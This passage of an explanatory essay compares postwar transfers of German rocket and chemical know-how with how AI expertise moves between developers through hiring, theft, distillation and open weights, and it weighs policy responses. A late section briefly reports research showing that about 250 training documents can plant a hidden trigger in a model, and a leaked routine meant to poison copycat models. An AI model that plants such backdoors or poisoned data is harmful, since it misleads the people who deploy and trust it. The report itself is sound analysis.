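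A few veterans of a project that employed thousands could know only part of what the whole organization had learned, and they came home to a country that had to build its own plutonium industry. By the same reasoning, the German specialists were less likely to have a large independent effect where they arrived in small numbers without the factories that had supported their work. This applies less to Huntsville, where more than a hundred colleagues arrived together and eventually had an industry to work with.

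MacKenzie and Spinardi also qualify their argument. They found nothing to rule out a crude bomb built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, and they write that South Africa's program did this to some extent. The time a copier needs therefore depends partly on how good the copy has to be. The Soviet Union needed 3.3 years to build an R-1 that could fly the full distance, but 5.4 years to bring one into service.

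## How know-how moves between AI developers, 2023–2026

Anyone who obtains an AI model's weights has an exact copy of the model and needs only suitable computers to run it. But the weights do not record how the developer made the model, so a company that wants to train a better one needs additional knowledge.

### What the weights leave out

The recipe for training a model sets how much text, code and other data to use, in what proportions and order, how strongly each batch changes the model's weights, and what practice tasks and feedback come afterwards. Someone who has the finished file can determine the model's size and structure, but very little of the recipe. It is especially hard to work out which data the developer collected and then threw away.

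Knowing which experiments failed is also valuable. Researchers usually try ideas on small models first, and some ideas that work there do not help at full size. A former employee may be able to tell a competitor in a sentence that an idea failed, and the competitor can then avoid spending computing time on it.

Running a large training job takes practice. Thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks, and a single fault can stop them all. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips. Engineers have to find the fault, work out whether the hardware or the training recipe caused it, and restart from a saved copy of the model without losing much work.

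Developers keep some of this knowledge in code and internal documents. Such unpublished methods and findings are called algorithmic secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a list of research questions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats protecting these secrets as a separate problem from protecting model weights.

Other knowledge stays with the staff. Wang, Feng and Sun argue in *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) that engineers learn what works and what breaks by running experiments, and that models and documentation do not capture what they learn. Their examples come from companies such as Airbnb and Netflix, which use AI in their products, so they are weaker evidence about the few companies that train the largest models.

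### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta's new Llama 4 model was poorly received in the spring of 2025, and the company was losing senior staff. It then formed a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited for it from competitors, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). In late June it signed four OpenAI researchers on a single day (Gurman and Wagner, 2025). In *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, Jackson (2025) counted seven recruits from OpenAI by 1 July, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame.

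Accounts of Meta's pay offers differ. The Decoder (2025), citing Wired, reported that the largest were worth $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and that at least ten such offers went to OpenAI staff. A Meta spokesperson called statements like this false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Both companies had reasons to misrepresent the offers, since OpenAI wanted to keep its staff and Meta did not want every candidate to expect the same sum. But OpenAI evidently took the offers seriously, because it raised its own pay. Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, compared the staff losses to a burglary, eMarketer reported.

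In October 2025 Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a company can employ leading researchers without being able to use what they know. But companies also cut jobs for other reasons, and Meta later launched a new family of models, Muse. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, one of Meta's best-known recruits of 2025, waited for that launch before leaving.

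Researchers also take know-how with them when they start or join other companies. Even if they leave every document behind, they can still know which experiments are worth running. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines in 2025. Luke Metz co-founded Thinking Machines (MediaPost, *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts*, 2026). He returned to OpenAI in 2026 and moved to Meta that August (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026), so he worked for three competing developers within about two years.

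### What the job records show

Famous researchers are a small and unusual group. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues traced the moves of AI workers in general, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, covering 2010 to 2022. They classified a job as AI-related if its title or description matched a list of keywords, and counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left was AI-related. From these moves they built yearly networks of firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

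AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The tenth of firms that hired the most AI workers made 55.8 percent of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83 percent, so AI hiring became more like other hiring.

But the leading firms in AI changed more often. Li and colleagues ranked firms with PageRank, a measure based on how many workers a firm attracts and how prominent their previous employers are. In the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of the top tenth kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the network of other workers. In Southeast Asia, only 32 percent did.

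Firms with a more central position also tended to have a higher market value a year later, even compared with firms that had similar numbers of AI workers. The difference was small, about 2.3 percent for a one-standard-deviation rise in the ranking. New staff may have brought valuable know-how. Promising companies may also attract both investors and researchers, though firms that rose sharply in the ranking also gained value relative to others with a similar history.

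The study is better evidence about AI work in general than about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Its ten most central American firms in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they miss the contest of 2025. They also count moves without measuring how much knowledge was transferred.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring knowledge. They used more than 460 million job records to map how AI workers moved among over 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. They then estimated how much a company's output depended on its own capital and labour, and how much on AI investment at the firms it hired from. Companies gained substantially from those firms' AI investment. After accounting for the number of workers, the gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent gain from ordinary information technology.

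The gain depended on where the workers came from. Hiring from firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments raised productivity significantly, while hiring from other firms brought little benefit. Productive companies might be better at attracting good staff, but the results held up when Wang and colleagues also used differences in how American states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect hiring for reasons largely unrelated to any one company's productivity. The study measured productivity across ordinary businesses, so a frontier AI developer may gain more or less from a new recruit.

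### China's limits on travel

Li and colleagues left out China and counted only moves within a region, so their data cannot show how many researchers moved between American and Chinese companies. Some prominent researchers did leave American companies for Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

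The Chinese government has been more concerned about people and companies leaving. In March 2026 it reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company that Meta was acquiring, from leaving China, according to CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese export-control centre. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the $2 billion purchase, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

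In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on managers of state-owned companies and researchers in sensitive fields. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were also asking researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek earlier in the year.

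At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that some executives in AI and chipmaking had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that this was not a complete travel ban, and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of all restricted staff. These reports rely on anonymous sources but have been consistent for several months.

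A public regulation that came into force on 15 September lets ministries stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security (Article 4, in Sinocism's bilingual text of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Article 4 limits some other exit bans to three years but sets no limit for this one. Under Article 6, officials need not tell the person about a ban if doing so could affect national security.

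The regulation adds no general requirement to get approval before travelling, as the Chinese lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) stress in *841 号令深度解读*. CISTEC reads it more broadly, as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security even if they have not broken a specific export rule. The wording fits the lawyers' reading better, because it requires a violation of some regulation. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that officials could define such terms loosely, and that only actual cases would show outsiders how far the powers reach.

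The reported approval system goes further than the published regulation because it applies to people for what they know rather than for any wrongdoing. InternetUA, again citing Bloomberg, reports that the system may make ambitious specialists choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict.

### American visa and export rules

The United States does not stop AI researchers from leaving in this way, but its export rules limit what technology foreigners may receive. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to that employee's country. The rules do not cover published information, so a researcher of any nationality can read a public paper or download a public model.

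The US government has been less consistent about model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. In September 2025 President Trump made it more expensive to bring know-how into the country by ordering a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new petitions for the H-1B visa, a common route for foreign engineers.

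### Lawsuits and the Linwei Ding case

Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, which does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so they usually cannot stop an employee from joining a competitor. They can sue if he takes confidential files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied its secrets before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Copied files leave traces that a company can show a judge, but it is much harder to prove that a former employee used something he remembered.

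The best-known criminal case, that of Linwei Ding, also involved copied files. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). During this period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

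The files described the hardware and software, including chip designs, that Google's data centres use to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They were therefore about running large training jobs, not a model's weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

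Ding was sentenced to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

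The Ding case is good evidence that an employee could take a large number of documents and go more than a year without Google stopping him. It is much weaker evidence that the documents were enough to build anything, because Ding offered investors his experience at Google as well as the technology, and prosecutors had to prove that he stole secrets but not that anyone could have used them.

### Papers, open weights and a rival's answers

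A developer can also learn from competitors without hiring their staff or stealing anything, because some companies publish many of their methods. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper that explained how the company had trained the model to reason. The paper also described two methods that the team had tried without success, a kind of finding that companies often keep to themselves.

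DeepSeek also made R1 an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, run the model and train it further. A company can start from a capable model without repeating the original training, but it still lacks most of the training recipe unless the developer publishes that too.

A third method, which developers call distillation, is to train a model on another model's answers. A company asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. DeepSeek openly used its own model, R1, to generate most of a set of about 800,000 examples, which it then used to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Distillation can transfer some of a model's skills without revealing how its developer produced them.

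Distillation also works on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, because customers can still see its answers. American developers generally forbid customers to use those answers to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. By September the American and Chinese sides were accusing each other of stealing their models' capabilities, according to AFP. China's internet regulator was also investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, InternetUA reported.

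### The gap between open and closed models

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly indicates how long a lead lasts. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, using its own index of general ability. The difference in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier used the same index to estimate a gap of three months.

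The gap may be slightly wider in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A model that trails the best closed ones can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a later version of a model AISI had tested, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

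The estimated lag depends on the choice of test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on tests whose questions were secret. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, or the models' training data may have included some of the questions. Estimates based on public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag.

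These figures don't show how the open developers caught up. Papers, distillation, former employees of American companies or the developers' own research could each have led to a four-month gap and the same benchmark scores. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models continuously on user feedback. A departing employee could explain that method to a competitor, but the competitor would still need enough users of its own.

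## What the postwar cases do and do not imply for AI

Several writers have compared the contest for AI researchers with Operation Paperclip, usually to argue that the United States should recruit more of them from abroad. According to *AI Talent War... Like a 'Second Operation Paperclip'*, in the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, the New York Times made the comparison about an October 2024 memorandum in which President Biden directed the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to attract foreign AI experts. The Korean article also wrongly credits Paperclip with the American lead in nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, the same month it began recruiting German specialists.

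In rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*, Jeremy Neufeld, an immigration specialist at the Institute for Progress (not the historian Michael Neufeld), proposes a new government office to recruit the best foreign researchers in AI, quantum computing and computer chips. The office would identify them, send scouts to approach them, and offer up to 80 of them a year permanent residence. Neufeld argues that a few exceptional people can decide which country leads a field, so keeping them from a rival is also valuable. The postwar recruiters had the same two motives, using German expertise themselves and denying it to rivals.

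His examples are weaker than the proposal. He writes that Paperclip's scientists won the space race, which gives von Braun's team too much credit. He also suggests that the United States could have denied China its lead in 5G mobile networks by recruiting Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer with an American doctorate. The Chinese company Huawei used Arikan's "polar codes", but he published them in an open journal, so Huawei could have read about them wherever he lived.

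Neufeld draws practical lessons from Paperclip. He notes that American recruiting went badly until the United States copied its allies and sent Germans to approach Germans. He also wants officials to find jobs for recruits before the recruits move, which would have spared Editha Karl-Kroupa six months of interviews. But he doesn't mention that Paperclip's officials asked for new security reports when the first ones would have kept out people they wanted. Officials today might be tempted to do the same for a brilliant candidate who failed their checks.

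War on the Rocks also cites Paperclip as evidence that a few talented individuals drive technological change. Küchemann's career in Britain supports this, but most of the successful postwar projects depended on groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead uses the precedent of immigrants who worked on the Manhattan Project. It argues for easier immigration for AI scientists and cites a survey in which 60 percent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties. This precedent is closer to the AI case because many of those immigrants, like the refugee chemists, had fled to the United States on their own. The chemists are the only group whose effect on their new country economists have measured with much rigour.

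*The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) compares AI with early computer weather forecasting, where researchers' moves from Japan to the United States and from the United States to Sweden helped determine where the field grew.

O'Reagan thinks countries should worry less about leaked data drives and more about exchanging students and scholars, because both sides gain from lasting contact. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson drawn by people who want a new Paperclip. He cites a history of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation that physicists found nearly impossible to learn from articles alone. His advice suits open science better than a race in which each side wants to stay ahead. He also underrates the importance of leaked drives for AI, since a drive can hold a complete model.

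The inferences below go beyond what any of these writers claim. They come from comparing the postwar cases with one another and asking whether the same reasoning works for AI.

### Guarding files when staff can leave

An AI developer that protects its files can still lose knowledge when its staff leave for competitors. Courtaulds sent a team to the plant at Dormagen but still needed the technicians who worked there. AI developers are investing in security, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Security staff can make files harder to copy, but researchers who leave will still know which experiments failed.

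However, AI research leaves far more written traces than rocketry did, because engineers produce code, settings, logs and messages as they work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed about 15,000 of its own research tasks by sampling a month of work records, Slack messages and other documents. Nobody who leaves can remember all that detail, so guarding documents protects a larger share of the know-how in AI than it did at a German chemical plant.

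Some of the most valuable knowledge can be stated briefly, though. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details might speed up its competitors' work. If a few paragraphs in a public report could help a competitor, so could an employee who remembers them. This knowledge is secret rather than tacit, but staff can still take it with them when they leave, even if the files are guarded.

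### Recruits and computing power

Kurt Tank's team gave India a good airframe, but India had no suitable engine for it. An expert recruited by an AI developer that lacks computing power may be in a similar position, because he needs chips to test his ideas at full scale. Fist, in testimony to the US House science committee, quotes the founder of DeepSeek as saying that the company's problem was never funding but "the embargo on high-end chips." Fist uses the quotation to defend export controls, and the founder had his own reasons to complain about them, but both agree that high-end chips were scarce.

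DeepSeek is also the best counterexample. Despite the embargo, it built a model close to the leading American ones with few recruits from abroad. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, traced more than 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that over half had never left China for study or work. This makes it hard to argue that Chinese progress depends on people trained in America. But the case fits the idea of absorptive capacity quite well. DeepSeek had its own trained staff and used American chips and research that Americans had published, so it could learn from outside without hiring many outsiders.

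Scarce computing power can make a recruit more valuable. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for ten large experiments a year, and seven of the ten it has planned will fail. A recruit who already knows which seven would save it 70 percent of that computing power. The same advice would save only 7 percent for a developer that can run a hundred. A company with almost no chips cannot use a frontier researcher, but one with a moderate supply might gain more from the researcher than the company with the most chips would.

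### How quickly expertise goes out of date

Gröttrup's colleagues fell behind because they saw no data from Soviet launches. AI researchers who lose access to current work may fall behind faster. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace (summarized in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

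If know-how loses its value at the same rate as models improve, a training method that would once have stayed useful for a year now lasts about six months. It lasts between eight and nine months if models improve at 1.4 times the old pace, and about four months if they improve at 2.9 times that pace. That assumption about know-how is crude, since a method can remain useful for several generations of models.

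General skills stay useful much longer than particular methods. Kurt Magnus found the fault at Kapustin Yar partly because of his general understanding of gyroscopes, and Küchemann did his most important work years after leaving Germany. A researcher who can diagnose a failing training run will probably still be able to after a year away. He can also read new papers and experiment with open-weight models during that year, while the Germans on Gorodomlya had nothing comparable. Keeping an expert from current work therefore protects a developer's latest methods for some months, but has much less effect on what he could contribute to a competitor over a career.

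Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, write that most commentary on senior scientists who move back to China is about why they leave, and seldom about how much the United States loses. They suspect the loss may be smaller than people assume. It probably depends on whether a scientist keeps doing original work after the move or mainly passes on what he already knew.

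### Coercion and confinement

Many German specialists in the Soviet Union stopped offering ideas once they believed that good work would delay their return home. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to come, in part through generous recruitment programs. If the postwar pattern applies, the researchers who were coerced will contribute less than their qualifications suggest.

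Soviet history also provides the best evidence against this inference. Korolev and Glushko designed rocket boosters and engines as prisoners, and the deported engine teams at Kuibyshev produced a working turboprop. Coercion seems to have done less harm where people had equipment, could test their designs and had some reason to hope for release. The deported missile designers were confined and had little to build, so it's hard to say how much each condition reduced their output.

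AI experiments might make it easier to notice when someone does poor work, because a manager can quickly test whether a proposed change improves a model. But managers can't test an idea that a researcher never mentions, which was the problem Soviet managers had.

China's travel restrictions are also much milder than deportation. A researcher who needs permission for a foreign holiday still lives at home and may have no wish to leave. The postwar evidence is therefore a good argument against forcing people to work in another country, but it reveals little about how travel restrictions affect researchers' daily work. The restrictions may have a larger effect on ambitious young researchers who have not yet decided where to build a career.

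### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that a copied file of code or weights is identical to the original. A drawing of the V-2 did not give the Soviet Union the right steel, and Zeiss's gyroscopes were less precise than the Siemens originals.

Getting other people's code to work can still take skill, but AI models increasingly have that skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Collins found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone, but a model can now reproduce many computational experiments from their code and data. A frontier training run is still far harder to reproduce than a paper's results.

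AI teams also get feedback faster than the rocket engineers did. Soviet engineers waited almost a year between their first series of V-2 launches and their first R-1 launches. An AI team can test many changes on a small model within days, so it can rediscover missing knowledge sooner. This advantage shrinks with full-size models, because a training run takes weeks or months and few developers can afford to repeat one.

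In 1945 the Allies could seize Germany's archives and decide where its specialists went. No government has that control over the world's AI researchers, who can usually change employers, so a recruiting country has to offer them something better than their current jobs. Many researchers also publish their work or discuss it with colleagues elsewhere. Ideas therefore spread in several directions at once, which makes it harder to credit a company's progress to the people it hired.

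### Know-how inside the models

An AI model can do some of the work of designing its successor, which a V-2 could not. Copying a model therefore also copies some of the skill needed to make a better one.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) explain that an expert who can't write down what he knows has to apply it himself, so his time limits how much of it a firm can use. AI models learn from examples, so they can pick up patterns that nobody has stated as rules, which the paper describes as encoding "tacit-like knowledge into model parameters." A firm can then run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle, so computing power replaces the expert's time as the limit. The paper's economic model assumes that all AI agents have the same fixed level of knowledge, so it doesn't show how much research skill today's AI models have.

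Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development its Claude models do. Anthropic sorted its list of tasks into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家 describes the level just below full autonomy as one where AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

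Claude may rate itself too generously, and a share of tasks is not a share of the value. But METR's evidence points in the same direction. The group reviewed internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR also found that AI could not yet, fully on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

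Someone who stole Claude's weights could partly replace recruited staff with them. The thief would get an assistant that can write code, run experiments and analyse results, in as many copies as the thief's computers could run. People would still be needed to choose which experiments matter and to notice when the results are misleading. The 26 percent would not carry over directly, because Claude achieved it with Anthropic's code, tools, computers and supervisors.

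The weights also might not contain Anthropic's algorithmic secrets. A model can describe how its developer trained it only if that information was in its training data or someone gives it the documents. A thief who took both the weights and the internal documents would be much better off. Much of the German material on American microfilm stayed unread, but a capable model can quickly search and translate a stolen archive and help apply what it finds. Documents alone are therefore likely to be more useful to a thief than they were in 1945.

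The thief would also have to trust the model. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. He adds that a leak of Anthropic's code in the spring of 2026 revealed a routine meant to poison models built to copy its product. Soviet engineers also worried about German sabotage, but they could at least inspect a missile before launching it.

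A competitor can also get this help without theft. Anyone can pay to use a public model, and capable open-weight models follow within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research skills of public models are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Stealing weights would mainly give a competitor an unreleased model, or a released one without its developer's restrictions.

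How long human recruits remain necessary depends on how quickly AI research is automated. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. If models reach that point, someone who stole them and had enough chips could do without most recruits. The jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months makes this plausible, but the remaining work may be harder to automate.

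### What each policy would cost

The surest way to keep know-how is to give the people who have it reasons to stay. Von Braun's team stayed together and later had rockets to build, while the German specialists on Gorodomlya had high pay but no influence. This suggests that AI researchers will care about interesting work and enough computing power as well as salary. Retaining them is already expensive, as the bidding between Meta and OpenAI showed. Rising pay also makes it harder for universities, governments and independent evaluators to hire people who understand the most advanced models.

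A developer can limit what a departing employee knows by compartmentalising its work, so that each team is told only what it needs. But teams can't catch mistakes in work they can't see. Von Braun took the opposite approach and circulated his laboratory chiefs' weekly notes. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much compartmentalisation would slow an AI developer. Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. For example, METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Compartmentalisation is probably worthwhile for a few short, valuable secrets, but not for ordinary research.

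**Limits on movement.** A paid waiting period between jobs would let the shortest-lived knowledge go out of date. Six months might be long enough for much of it, if METR's central estimate is right. But the employer would pay someone to do nothing, and a small company might be unable to hire an experienced person when it needed one. Stopping people from leaving the country has greater drawbacks. It discourages foreigners from coming and gives residents a reason to leave before the rules apply to them. It also does nothing about know-how that has already spread through papers and open models.

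**Open recruitment.** Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, conclude that American strength in AI rests on Chinese talent. A country that turns such people away loses their work immediately and may hand it to a competitor. Semafor's *China recruits top researchers from US as race for talent heats up* (2025) reports that several acclaimed scientists have returned to China after long careers in the United States. Yu Xie, a Princeton sociologist, told ABC 17 News that Chinese universities see recent American policy, including research cuts and higher visa fees, as "a gift from Trump". The Defense Department has also used only about 30 percent of its special allotment of 100 visas for researchers, according to rebuilding.tech.

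The risk is that recruits will later take what they have learned to another country, as FIAT feared in 1945. Johnston and Zegart found in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But a sample of people who worked on a Chinese company's models will include many who went to China and few who settled in the United States, so it can't show how many Chinese researchers in the United States go home. Even those who do leave may have contributed years of work first, so a government that wants to limit the loss would gain more by making it easy for researchers to stay than by refusing to admit them.
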